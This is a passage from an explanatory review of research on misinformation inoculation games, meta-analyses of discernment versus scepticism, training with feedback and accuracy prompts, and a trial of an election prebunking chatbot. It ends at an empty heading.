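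The large number of false tweets may also have made people stricter, since even the *Tetris* group became slightly stricter the second time. But this can't fully explain the change, because the *Bad News* group saw the same mix of tweets and became much stricter. *Go Viral!* players also became stricter in studies with equal numbers of true and false posts.

### The designers' reply

The games' designers have argued that belief in true posts fell because of the particular posts tested, not because players became generally distrustful. According to Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, Basol and colleagues interpreted the *Go Viral!* results this way because the effect on true posts was small and varied between studies.

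The designers had already raised the possibility of such item effects in *Disentangling Item and Testing Effects in Inoculation Research on Online Misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues). Some players in that study rated headline set A before *Bad News* and set B afterwards, and others did the reverse, so each set was rated both by people who had played and by people who hadn't yet. In the reanalysis, people who rated set A after the game were stricter than those who rated it before, with B″D at 0.36 instead of 0.21, but there was almost no difference for set B. AUC did not differ significantly for either set.

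Set B was easier, with a wider gap between the ratings of true and false headlines before the game. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham think the contrast suggests that the game makes people stricter mainly about ambiguous headlines. The contrast also supports the designers' point that a test with two true headlines can produce different results depending on which two the researchers choose.

*Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) used a similar arrangement. Belief in real headlines fell among players who rated set A first and rose among those who rated set B first. The researchers concluded that the game had not caused these changes, because the sets had differed in believability from the start. That is a good explanation, since a game that spreads distrust should not raise belief in real headlines in either group.

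A badly chosen set of posts is a less convincing explanation for the studies in which everyone, including a control group, rated the same posts twice, because it would have affected the *Tetris* players as well. In Victoria, four teams using somewhat different tweets all found that belief in true tweets fell after *Bad News* but not significantly after *Tetris*. The effect in the *Go Viral!* trial was not small, at 0.45 standard deviations for true posts and 0.56 for false ones, and it was similar in all three languages.

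The designers could still argue that these true posts were unusual. Graham and colleagues accept that their true tweets may have had more of the features that *Bad News* warns about than most true tweets do. If so, the distrust would be real, but the studies would overestimate how much players would distrust ordinary news.

### Later tests

Not every study finds that these games improve discernment or make players stricter. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues tested *Bad News* with a larger set of true and false headlines that had appeared online, and found no effect on either discernment or strictness.

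Iyengar, Gupta and Priya tested *Bad News* on 1,002 adults from Indian universities. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham analysed the data and found an unusually large gain in discernment, with AUC rising by 0.45 standard deviations. But the study had no control group, and all participants saw the same set of headlines before the game and the same second set after it, so the gain may have occurred because the second set was easier to judge.

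Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, repeated the test on 150 Indian participants with the same headlines, but about half saw the two sets in reverse order. AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and players did not become significantly stricter. The sample was large enough to detect a gain much smaller than the original one. Players who saw the headlines in the original order did not improve either, so headline order doesn't clearly explain the first result. The retest also had no control group and used only two true headlines in each test.

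Seabrooke and colleagues list several small gains from other recent studies. Among Swedish school students, for example, AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91 after *Bad News*, again without a control group, an effect they regard as negligible. They recommend comparing *Bad News* with a version that has the same posts and game features but no training in spotting fake news, rather than with *Tetris*, whose players see no misinformation. The designers have also responded to the concern about real news by changing the training, as Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) did in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*.

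## Why do the pooled analyses reach opposite conclusions?

Two large pooled analyses from 2025 disagree about how inoculation affects judgement. One found that it improves discernment without making people stricter, and the other found that it makes people stricter without improving discernment. Neither covers lessons that an AI system wrote or delivered.

The favourable result comes from *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, in which Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable. Participants did not become more sceptical or more credulous overall. In a passage that Stafford quotes, the researchers conclude that inoculation can be used widely "without concerns about breeding generalized distrust". One of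 the researchers, Sander van der Linden, has worked on *Bad News* since its first evaluation.

The unfavourable result comes from a preprint by Sun, Bai and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*. They pooled 30 experiments on several kinds of training and found that neither inoculation nor media literacy lessons improved discernment, but both made people more inclined to call information false. Paying people for correct answers improved discernment without increasing this tendency.

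### How the two analyses work

Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the effect in each experiment and the average effect across experiments at the same time. The model moves a surprising estimate from a small experiment towards the average, but adjusts estimates from large experiments less because their own data carry more weight.

A hierarchical model can estimate discernment and response bias directly from people's answers. Pfänder and Altay explain one way to do this in *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?*, their plan for a separate synthesis. For a single experiment, the core of their model is:

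P("true") = Φ(b₀ + b₁V + b₂T + b₃VT)

Φ reverses the function z, turning a position on the standard bell curve back into a proportion. V is ½ for a true claim and −½ for a false one, and T is ½ for people who had the training and −½ for the control group. With this coding, b₃ is the change in d' that the training causes, and −b₂ is the change in c. In the full model, discernment and strictness can also differ between individuals.

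Sun and colleagues instead calculated d' and c for each participant, then compared the groups in a network meta-analysis, which can compare treatments that no experiment has tested against each other. For example, if one experiment tests a game against no training and another tests payments against no training, researchers can use the shared control condition to estimate how the game compares with payments.

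The table gives Sun and colleagues' main results relative to control groups. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% chance of containing the true value if the model is right.

| Treatment | People treated | Change in d' | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | 729 | 0.00 (−0.13 to 0.14) | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.21) |
| Media literacy lessons | 5,015 | 0.08 (−0.00 to 0.16) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.16) |
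| Writing letters to elders | 1,458 | 0.05 (−0.09 to 0.20) | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) |
| Financial incentives | 1,246 | 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05) |
| Accuracy prompts | 1,150 | 0.04 (−0.10 to 0.20) | 0.00 (−0.09 to 0.09) |

For inoculation, the best estimate is no change in discernment, but the interval includes small gains like those in the game trials. The rise in AUC among *Bad News* players in the 2020 trial is equivalent to a rise in d' of about 0.09. The interval rules out a gain as large as the one from payments. For media literacy, almost the whole interval is above zero, so a small gain is more likely than none, even though the abstract says that these lessons did not improve discernment.

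The shift in c is also small. The invented control group from earlier accepted 80 of every 100 true claims and 40 of every 100 false ones. If its d' stayed the same and its c rose by 0.10, it would accept about 3 fewer true claims and 4 fewer false ones. If instead its d' rose by 0.20 and its c stayed the same, the pattern Simchon and colleagues describe, it would accept about 3 more true claims and 4 fewer false ones. The results of the two syntheses could therefore match for false claims and still differ on whether inoculation makes people believe true claims less.

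### How much of the preprint is about inoculation?

The preprint's reported sample size of 30,530 counts pre-tests and follow-ups as separate data points. Only 729 of the 19,260 data points in the main comparison (just under 4%) came from people who had received inoculation, which is a small sample to compare with 33 inoculation experiments.

The way Sun and colleagues handled ratings may have made the group smaller. They converted every rating to "true" or "false", treated the midpoint of a scale as a missing answer, and excluded participants with missing answers. Overall, they lost about 28% of participants. Inoculation studies probably lost more than most, because evaluations of *Bad News* usually use a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4. Someone who chooses 4 for one post in ten has about a 12% chance of rating 20 posts without choosing it. If the rule excluded everyone who chose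 4 even once, the people left would be unusually sure of their answers and might respond differently to a lesson.

Sun and colleagues also ran a check using only studies whose scales had no midpoint, but none of the participants in that check had received inoculation. The check therefore can't show whether the exclusions affected the inoculation result.

One study Sun and colleagues drew on, *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, tested several lessons. Its comparison of one lesson with a control group involved about 1,750 people. If the two groups were about equal in size, that lesson alone had more participants than the 729 in the preprint's inoculation group, so Sun and colleagues must have excluded much of the study or counted it under another heading.

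Two other claims in the preprint's abstract are easy to misread. The first is that discernment improved after three to four weeks, but the figures behind this are for the control groups. Their d' was 0.18 higher at four weeks than straight after the experiment, and the change was 0.22 lower for inoculated people. The second is that older and better-educated people showed improved discernment "after the intervention". In the supplement, these are differences between age and education groups, not effects of training.

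### Different studies, and a possible shared flaw

Simchon and colleagues used only experiments by their own research group. Sun and colleagues searched four databases in January 2024 and again that October, and narrowed nearly 25,000 records to 30 experiments. Their preprint's list of articles includes two game papers from Simchon's group, one on headline sets A and B and one on feedback exercises. It doesn't include the 2019 survey, the trials by Basol and colleagues or the group's large set of video experiments. The two syntheses can therefore have only a few experiments in common.

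The preprint also includes outside tests, such as the four student replications in Victoria. Its main analysis leaves out people who played the designers' revised games with added feedback.

Stafford thinks the best reason to doubt the favourable result is that the 33 experiments come from one extended group. If they share a flaw, such as false posts that are unrealistically easy to spot, pooling them won't remove it. He argues that 33 similar studies should not count as 33 times the evidence of one contrary study from elsewhere.

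Suppose chance moves each study's estimate of d' by about 0.2 in either direction, and unrealistic posts add 0.1 to every estimate. Averaging 33 studies reduces the chance error to about 0.035, but the pooled result is still 0.1 too high, even though it looks very precise.

According to Sun and colleagues, the feedback experiments took their two sets of posts from earlier research on *Bad News*, which is some evidence that the group's studies share test items. Reusing posts makes studies easier to compare, but any quirk in those posts would affect several studies in the same direction. For instance, if most of the false posts came from imitation accounts, players could improve just by checking account names, which would help less on a feed where false posts came from real accounts.

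Stafford doesn't claim to have found such a flaw. He praises the synthesis for its preregistration, open data and open code, and says it moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works. But he mentions an independent study from 2024 in which people became more sceptical without becoming more discerning, and thinks researchers need to explain why results differ between laboratories.

A shared flaw can't explain the whole disagreement, because the 2023 reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also used only papers by the games' designers and their colleagues, yet found that players became stricter. Unrealistic posts could make discernment look better than it is, but they don't explain why one analysis of the group's data found more strictness and another didn't. The newer synthesis includes many more experiments, some of which may have used better tests or better training. Adding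 videos doesn't fully explain the different result, since Simchon and colleagues report no increase in response bias for games either.

### Manipulative posts and false posts

The two syntheses also describe discernment differently. Simchon and colleagues write about telling credible content from manipulative content and reliable news from unreliable news, while Sun and colleagues write about judging whether information is true or false. These overlap somewhat, because some experiments in the preprint also had participants judge how reliable a post was. But a lesson about manipulation techniques could easily improve scores more on one kind of test than on the other.

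The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarises five experiments on a video designed to help people notice emotional language. After watching it, people were better at identifying emotional manipulation but no better at telling true content from false. A pooled analysis that counted the first result as better discernment would show an improvement, while one that counted only judgements of truth would show no effect.

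Even in tests of manipulation detection, the result can depend on which comparison researchers report. Biddlestone and colleagues showed 1,583 people videos about polarisation, conspiracy theories and fake experts. Each video improved detection of the manipulative content it covered and did not change how people saw other content. But only the polarisation video clearly improved discernment, measured as the difference between how people judged the two kinds of content. An effect can be significant for manipulative posts and not for neutral ones even when the difference between those effects is too uncertain to count as a finding.

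The climate study shows that a lesson can also affect judgements of truth selectively, improving judgement of some false claims without making people reject true ones. Participants judged true and false statements, some supporting climate action and others arguing for delay. A lesson about accuracy improved their judgement of false statements that argued for delay by 0.11 standard deviations. For the other three kinds of statement, including true ones that argued for delay, any effect was too small for the researchers to consider meaningful.

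The choice of true posts, a weakness of several early game studies, also matters here. In an experiment by Maertens and colleagues (2020), the average rating of real news fell from 5.71 to 5.30 among 58 people who received inoculation. The researchers called this measure unreliable because it used so few items, and thought the particular headlines might partly explain the fall. A more advanced model can't correct for true items that are few or unusually easy.

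### Repeated tests and the choice of model

The preprint's data confirm that people can become stricter without any lesson. In the control groups that Sun and colleagues analysed, c was about 0.18 higher after the experiment than before. This is larger than the 0.10 shift they attribute to inoculation.

However, before-and-after comparisons probably don't explain the conflict. The preprint's main estimates compare trained people with control groups, and Stafford describes the central graph in Simchon and colleagues' paper as doing the same. In the 2023 reanalysis, strictness also rose more in the game groups than in the control groups.

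The statistical model could have a larger effect. Because Sun and colleagues calculated d' separately for each person, their results depend on how they adjusted perfect scores. Under the common adjustment described earlier, someone who correctly judges all 10 true claims and all 10 false ones has a d' of 3.29. With only three of each, a perfect score gives 1.93. A short test therefore lowers the maximum d', leaving people who were already near it little room to improve. A model that uses everyone's raw answers together doesn't need this adjustment.

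The limit would make real gains look smaller, which could help explain why the preprint found no improvement. It is less clear why the limit would also make people look stricter. Running both models on the same experiments, with the same rule for midpoint answers, would show how much the choice of method affects the results.

### Other pooled results

Older syntheses don't settle the question, mainly because so few of the studies they cover measured discernment. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies with 42,530 participants. Of these studies, 31 reported how credible people found misinformation, 26 did so for real information, and only 12 reported discernment. The average changes in belief in false and true claims therefore come from partly different sets of studies, so subtracting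 one from the other doesn't give a reliable measure of discernment.

Three studies in the synthesis had reported effects in raw units, such as points on a rating scale, which Lu and colleagues converted. In a letter to the journal that published the synthesis, Loughnan and colleagues (2025) said that the conversion used implausible sample sizes and that this affected the results for both misinformation and real information. They also objected to how Lu and colleagues separated active lessons from passive ones.

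An incorrect sample size can distort a pooled result in two ways. Suppose a study has two equal groups of n people and reports only a difference in ratings and its standard error. Researchers can estimate the standard deviation by multiplying the standard error by √(n/2), then divide the difference by that estimate to get a standardised effect. If the n they use is four times too large, the estimated standard deviation doubles and the standardised effect halves. The study also looks twice as precise as it is, so the incorrect effect gets too much weight in the pooled average.

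A larger synthesis, *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, pooled 40 studies from 2020 to 2024 with 85,373 participants. Inoculation lowered the perceived credibility of misleading content by 0.35 standard deviations and people's willingness to share it by 0.23. Both outcomes concern only misleading content, so the synthesis can't distinguish better discernment from general distrust.

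Pfänder and Altay's own synthesis could eventually provide a more independent test. They planned in advance to analyse discernment and response bias separately, and to compare trained people with control groups. In June 2025, they presented the 13 experiments they had collected so far, with 18,654 participants (Pfänder and Altay, 2025, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*). Four tested media literacy lessons, and the rest tested labels, banners and instructions to suppress emotion. None tested an inoculation game or video. Pfänder and Altay concluded that it was not yet clear whether such interventions help people better tell true information from false or just make them more sceptical.

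The project will take studies from four existing reviews, including the preprint by Sun and colleagues, according to its *Literature Search* page. A later result from the project would therefore be based on some of the same experiments as the preprint, though the analysis could differ.

### Which explanations does the evidence support?

The best-supported explanation for the disagreement is that the analyses pooled different studies. The favourable synthesis used one group's experiments, while the unfavourable one drew on a wider literature but included very few people who had received inoculation. The kind of test probably matters too, because participants in the emotional-language experiments got better at spotting manipulation but not at judging truth. How much it matters depends on how many of the 33 experiments used each kind of test.

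The preprint's treatment of midpoint answers is another plausible cause because it could have removed many of the inoculated participants, but the available comparisons don't show which way it moved the result. There is little evidence that before-and-after comparisons explain the disagreement. For games and videos, the favourable synthesis is stronger evidence about results in the designers' own tests, and the preprint is too imprecise to overturn it. Neither analysis shows that trained people will keep believing true claims that use the techniques they have just learned to distrust.

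## What in the training decides whether people also doubt true claims?

The value of spotting a manipulation technique for judging truth depends on how much more common the technique is in false claims than in true ones, and on how many false claims people see. Several teams have added accuracy reminders or practice on true posts to the training to see what keeps people from doubting too much. Researchers and game designers wrote all of this training, so the results are only indirect evidence about lessons from an AI system.

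### When a technique is a useful clue

Suppose a reader who has had a lesson on emotional language sees 1,000 posts, 200 of them false. Emotional language appears in 65% of the false posts and 40% of the true ones, or 130 false posts and 320 true ones. A post with emotional language is therefore still probably true, although its chance of being false is about 29% (130 out of 450), compared with 20% for all posts.

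The change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the share of false claims with the technique divided by the share of true claims with it:

odds of being false, given the technique = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Here the odds beforehand are 1 to 4, or 0.25, and the ratio is 65 ÷ 40, or about 1.6. Multiplying them gives odds of about 0.41, or a 29% chance. If 60% of true posts used emotional language, the ratio would be only about 1.1, and the chance would rise from 20% to about 21%.

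Someone who treats the technique as proof of falsehood ignores this ratio. The table shows how that mistake would affect the control group from the earlier signal-detection example, who believed 80 of every 100 true claims and 40 of every 100 false ones (d' = 1.10). After the lesson, they also reject every post with emotional language. The calculation assumes that emotional language did not affect which posts they believed before the lesson.

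| True posts with the technique | Chance that a post with it is false | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76% | 0.76 | 0.14 | 1.79 |
| 40% | 29% | 0.48 | 0.14 | 1.03 |
| 60% | 21% | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.61 |

These readers spot the technique perfectly in all three cases. When true posts rarely use it, the readers' discernment improves a great deal. When 40% of true posts use it, the readers stop believing 52 of the false posts and 256 of the true ones, and their discernment is slightly worse than before the lesson.

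In a podcast interview, *Gordon Pennycook on how to improve a prebunking technique*, the psychologist argues that whether it is good for people to become more sensitive to emotional language depends on whether the emotional posts they see are more likely to be true or false.

A warning can also increase doubt by making people think falsehoods are more common. If a reader comes to believe that half of all posts are false, the same formula gives a 62% chance that a post with emotional language is false. For a post without it, the chance rises from 13% to 37%. The reader would then doubt both kinds of post more, even while correctly using emotional language as a clue.

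### Warnings and tips

*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) reports a May 2017 test of a general warning on 2,994 Americans recruited online. Like one that Facebook had shown its users, the warning gave advice on identifying false information. Participants then rated the accuracy of six false and three true political headlines on a scale from 1 to 4. The warning lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.08 points and of true ones by 0.12. The difference between the two was not significant, so there is no sign that the warning improved discernment.

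The true headlines covered major news, such as Neil Gorsuch's confirmation to the Supreme Court a month earlier. People can therefore become more suspicious of even well-known true stories, although the effect was small.

Some participants saw tags attributed to fact-checkers on four of the six false headlines. A "Disputed" tag lowered belief in the headline by 0.24 points and a "Rated false" tag by 0.34, and neither lowered belief in the true headlines. Among people who saw "Rated false" tags, the general warning no longer lowered belief in true headlines, but the same pattern was not significant for "Disputed" tags. A general warning leaves people to work out which claims it applies to, and perhaps the "Rated false" tags made it clear which headlines to doubt.

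Clayton and colleagues suggest that a warning may simply make people think about misleading information. They compare the result to research on eyewitnesses, who sometimes overcorrect after a warning about misinformation and then recognise fewer true details.

*A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* reports better results for tips based on Facebook's campaign, from experiments around elections in the United States and India. People who saw the tips rated both mainstream and false headlines as less accurate, but the drop was significantly larger for false ones. The researchers count this as better discernment, but Higham and colleagues showed that a wider gap between average ratings can also appear when people only use the rating scale differently.

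*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) compared six approaches with 6,127 participants in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each person in a treatment group saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page, then rated three true and two false statements on a four-point scale. Three of the approaches copied common practice, and the other three were the researchers' attempts to avoid side effects. For example, the standard media literacy tips covered fake news, and the alternative tips covered biased reporting.

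The table shows changes in points compared with a control group. A dash means that the change was not statistically significant.

| Approach | False, US | True, US | False, Poland | True, Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check focused on who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.21 | – |
| Fact-check focused on the claim | −0.37 | – | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| Tips on fake news | −0.14 | – | – | – |
| Tips on biased news | – | −0.10 | – | −0.16 |
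| News about misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 | – | −0.13 |
| Same, noting that misinformation is limited | −0.27 | −0.13 | – | −0.14 |

In the abstract, Hoes and colleagues write that all the interventions lowered belief in false information and harmed the credibility of factual information. The results for each country are less uniform. In Hong Kong, no intervention significantly affected belief in either true or false statements. In the United States and Poland, the tips on bias significantly lowered belief in true statements, while the usual tips on fake news did not, but the difference between the two kinds of tips was not significant. The study used only three true statements, so small differences between these results mean little.

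The discernment gap widened only after the fact-checks, and only in the United States. In Poland, news about misinformation narrowed it. Fact-checks are a form of debunking, so the one clear success came from correcting particular claims.

The last row is relevant to the idea that warnings work by making falsehoods seem more common. Those participants read that misinformation is less widespread than people often suggest, yet their belief in true statements fell about as much as it did after ordinary coverage. The reassurance may have been too weak, since more than a third of all participants failed a check on whether they had noticed their treatment's main point. Hoes and colleagues think giving an actual number might work better.

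Most approaches had no effect on trust in scientists, journalists or other institutions, and in the United States all the effects on belief had disappeared a week later. People became more doubtful about particular statements for a short time, which is milder than losing trust in news or science as a whole.

### Reminders about accuracy

The five experiments on emotional language mentioned earlier also tested a possible remedy, combining inoculation with accuracy prompts. In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) showed 7,286 people online headlines based on real stories, both true and false, with and without emotional manipulation. The training video alone did not improve participants' judgements of truth.

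If the researchers added emotional language equally often to true and false headlines, its likelihood ratio was 1, and noticing it could not help anyone judge truth. The result shows that people who learn to spot a technique don't automatically get better at judging truth by other means. The video might still help where false posts are more emotional than true ones.

Discernment improved when Pennycook and colleagues combined the video with an accuracy prompt, a short reminder to consider whether content is true. The improvement came from greater belief in true headlines, the opposite of general distrust. This may be because the prompt reminded people that they were judging truth, so they stopped judging headlines by their emotional language, but the experiments did not test this explanation directly.

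The accuracy prompt did not improve discernment on its own. Earlier support for such prompts mostly concerns what people share. Pennycook and Rand's *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread* pooled 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that the prompts improved the quality of the news people were willing to share. People can share better news without getting better at judging it if they already knew which stories were doubtful but had not stopped to think about it.

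A reminder about accuracy also produced the only gain in discernment in *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*. That trial tested six short texts on 6,816 people. Each text warned that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to cast doubt on climate science and action. One then advised readers to ask themselves how accurately a message described the state of climate science. The others covered:

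- the scientific consensus
- the trustworthiness of climate scientists
- the costs and benefits of climate action
- moral reasons to act
- the good feelings that come from acting

Participants next read 20 real tweets containing climate disinformation and later judged ten true and ten false statements. A comparison group read the tweets without any lesson. People who had read the accuracy text got about 0.36 more answers right out of 20 than the comparison group, and their discernment was 0.17 standard deviations higher. People who saw neither tweets nor lessons scored about 0.3 higher than the comparison group, so the gain from the accuracy text roughly made up for the tweets' damage.

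The researchers also used signal detection theory to check whether the lessons made people readier to answer "false". None of the six lessons did so by as much as 0.2 standard deviations, the smallest effect the trial was designed to rule out. This is good evidence that a warning need not make people much stricter. But the comparison group had just read 20 misleading tweets, which may already have put them on guard and left the lessons less room to make people stricter.

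The accuracy text combined some form of warning with a question about accuracy, like the successful combination in Pennycook and colleagues' experiments. It did not explain any manipulation technique. Unlike their combination, it helped by improving people's judgement of false statements rather than by increasing their belief in true ones.

### Practice with feedback

Practice on both true and false posts can show people how often honest posts use the same techniques as false ones. A player who flags a headline and then learns it was true has a reason to be less strict next time. The original *Bad News* doesn't give players this feedback.

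Leder and colleagues added this kind of practice to *Bad News* and to *Harmony Square*, a similar game in which the player runs an influence campaign in a peaceful community. In their first experiment, 191 people played *Bad News* and then rated nine false and three true posts. Half of them, chosen at random, also tried to name the technique in each post, then learned whether the post was real and whether their rating was correct. A week later, everyone rated the posts they had seen before the game.

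Players who got no feedback rated false posts 0.14 standard deviations lower after the game than before it, and rated true posts about the same. Compared with them, players who got feedback lowered their ratings of false posts by a further 0.56 and raised their ratings of true posts by 1.03.

Part of that effect may have come from the rating scale. Players received positive feedback only for rating a false post 1 or 2, or a true one 6 or 7, so they may have learned to give more extreme answers. To test this, the second experiment compared three kinds of feedback among just over 300 people in Britain. The figures show changes relative to the change in players without feedback, in standard deviations.

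| Feedback after *Bad News* | False posts | True posts |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the rating was correct | −0.35 | +0.47 |
| The same, plus the ideal rating of 1 or 7 | −0.71 | +0.74 |
| The same as the first, plus practice naming the technique | −0.21 (unclear) | +0.41 |

Showing the ideal rating produced the largest changes, as expected if extreme answers explain some of the effect. But simple feedback also worked, and all three versions raised belief in true posts. Practice at naming the technique added nothing and may have weakened the effect on false posts. Leder and colleagues suggest that it distracted people from judging how reliable a post was. If so, any lesson that spends most of its time on naming techniques could have the same problem.

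The other four experiments took place inside the public versions of the games. Players judged four or five headlines at the end and saw a comment on each answer. *Harmony Square* players who called a real headline misleading saw a warning against being too sceptical, which included the line "sometimes a headline is just a headline". The next table shows how ratings changed from before to after the game, in points on a seven-point scale.

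| Game and test posts | Players | Feedback | False posts | True posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmony Square* | 257 | No | −0.38 | −0.36 |
| *Harmony Square*, same posts | 302 | Yes | −0.19 | +0.77 |
| *Bad News* | 960 | No | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| *Bad News*, same posts | 930 | Yes | −0.26 | +0.20 |
| *Bad News*, second set of posts | 419 | Yes | −0.18 | +0.19 |
| *Bad News*, the *Harmony Square* posts | 882 | Yes | −0.16 | +0.36 |

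Even in this test by the games' own designers, both games lowered belief in true posts when players got no feedback, whereas belief in true posts rose when they did. Players who got feedback were also less suspicious of false posts than players who didn't, so some of the benefit came from making people more willing to believe posts in general. The rest was better discernment, because the groups differed much more on true posts than on false ones.

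How much feedback helps is uncertain. In the *Bad News* test with 930 players, the discernment gap grew by 0.30 standard deviations, but the reported effect on AUC was only 0.06. In *Harmony Square*, the corresponding figures were 0.57 and 0.39. The researchers couldn't assign players at random, so the groups with and without feedback played in different weeks and may have differed in other ways. None of the six experiments tested feedback without a game, so practice with feedback might have worked just as well alone.

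Leder and colleagues argue that critics have exaggerated the danger of the original games. Someone who lowers a rating for a true headline from 6.5 to 6 out of 7 still finds it very reliable, and a brief exercise reversed the effect. They also cite British research in which regional vaccine uptake was related to belief in fake news but not to belief in real news. These are fair reasons not to treat a small drop in ratings as a collapse of trust. But people who play a version without the exercise don't get its benefit, and when ratings start near the middle of the scale, a smaller drop is enough to turn them into disbelief.

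### Learning from examples alone

Critics of the original games have tested practice without any lesson on manipulation. In *An inductive learning intervention to improve news veracity discernment*, Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered experiments with 1,135 people in total. Inductive learning means working out a category from examples. Participants classified a mix of true and false news headlines as "true" or "false" and found out immediately whether they were right.

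In the first experiment, with 214 people, the training significantly improved discernment compared with a control group, but a Bayesian analysis found only weak evidence for the effect. The second experiment added game features, including performance-based badges, and the effect was smaller. Because the headlines got harder during the training, Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues suspected that the badges made people notice they were getting worse and lose motivation.

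They reversed the order in the third experiment, putting the hard headlines first. Discernment improved significantly again, this time with strong Bayesian evidence. They proposed the explanation about motivation after the disappointing result, and the third experiment doesn't prove it. The order of examples and the way people see their scores may matter as much as whether they get feedback.

These experiments suggest that people can improve without learning the name of any technique. They may pick up many weak clues, such as how specific a headline is, and learn roughly how reliable each one is. But these clues may work only for one period or kind of news. On an unfamiliar topic, someone trained on political headlines might have few useful clues, while a lesson on fake experts could still apply.

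### How strong is the support for each ingredient?

Feedback on true and false examples has the best support. It improved judgement in both of Leder and colleagues' randomised experiments and in two of the three inductive-learning experiments. Teams on opposite sides of the dispute about games have therefore found it useful. The evidence that it also protects belief in true posts comes mainly from Leder and colleagues' experiments, and each randomised test used only three true posts. Leder and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies of feedback without a game had mixed results. An AI assistant could give feedback on every answer, but users might then rely on it instead of learning to judge for themselves.

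Moderate evidence supports reminding people about accuracy, but only alongside a warning or lesson. Two large projects found benefits from this combination, and neither found that it lowered belief in true claims. The gain in the climate trial was small, and the pooled results in Sun and colleagues' preprint give little reason to expect much from a reminder alone. The decoupling instruction is a more specific reminder that a claim is not false just because it uses a persuasion technique.

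It is sensible to include true examples in training, but their separate effect is unknown. Every successful feedback exercise here included them, and no experiment compared such an exercise with a version that used only false posts. The likelihood ratio gives a reason to include true posts that use the technique, such as an emotional but accurate hurricane warning. If learners practised only on manipulative falsehoods and plain truths, the technique would look like near-perfect proof that a post is false, as in the first row of the invented example. They could then apply that rule to a feed where it is wrong most of the time.

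## What have tests of prebunking chatbots shown?

The two main trials of prebunking chatbots both found signs that people resisted misinformation better afterwards. In the larger one, US voters believed election rumours slightly less. In the smaller one, people who had debated a chatbot kept more of their confidence in true beliefs after reading an essay against them, although this result depended on how the data were analysed. The election trial measured belief only in false claims and the debate trial only in true ones, so neither can show whether a chatbot helps people tell true claims from false ones.

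### How the election chatbot worked

Linegar and colleagues ran their experiment with 5,432 registered voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. Participants first rated several election rumours and said how confident they were that officials would count votes accurately. The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of two topics. The voter fraud topic covered claims that non-citizens' votes could decide results in Arizona and Nevada. The voter rolls topic covered "ghost voters", such as dead people still registered in New Mexico, and voters supposedly more than 150 years old.

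About half the participants received prebunking on their topic. The other half received a placebo, which was similar material about making a plan to vote and about laws that stop people with felony convictions from voting. In each group, roughly 90% talked to a chatbot and 10% read articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the material.

The chatbot divided its work among three agents, each with its own job:

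- The first classified each message from the user, for example as an answer, a question, a disagreement or an attempt to take control of the bot.
- The second kept track of the script and decided whether to follow up, repeat the question or move on.
- The third wrote the reply, using the prebunking articles and facts about election security, mostly from a US government agency.

In the prebunking version, the chatbot first offered "a refresher about claims of election fraud". It then introduced a rumour, refuted it and asked for the person's reaction, and did the same with a second rumour. Finally, it asked whether the person now thought about the claims differently. People could skip questions. This was fact-based prebunking, because the chatbot refuted particular rumours and did not teach people to recognise manipulation techniques.

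Everyone, including the placebo group, then read two short published articles that promoted the rumours on their topic, and answered the questions again. About a week later, after the election, 4,385 of them answered a third time.

### What changed

The table shows the difference between the prebunking and placebo groups, in points on scales that Linegar and colleagues describe as running from 0 to 10. The figures combine results for the chatbot and the articles, but nearly nine in ten participants were in the chatbot groups.

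| Outcome | Straight afterwards | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumour on the person's own topic | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in the rumours on the other topic | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08 (not significant) |

Part of the immediate effect came from preventing the articles that promoted the rumours from increasing belief in them. After reading the articles, the placebo group believed the rumours 0.19 points more than at the start, while the prebunking group believed them 0.13 points less. The immediate effect was about 0.3 points among Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike, although Republicans' average belief started at around 7 and Democrats' at around 2.5.

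These changes are small. The average rating started at 4.7, so most people still believed roughly what they had before. One reason may be that many people barely used the chatbot, as 31% of those sent to it wrote fewer than three messages. When Linegar and colleagues left these people out, along with people who skipped past the articles, the immediate effect on belief in the rumour grew to 0.46 points. But people were less likely to engage with the prebunking chatbot (67%) than with the placebo chatbot (71%), so this analysis no longer compares groups formed purely at random.

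### A chatbot or an article?

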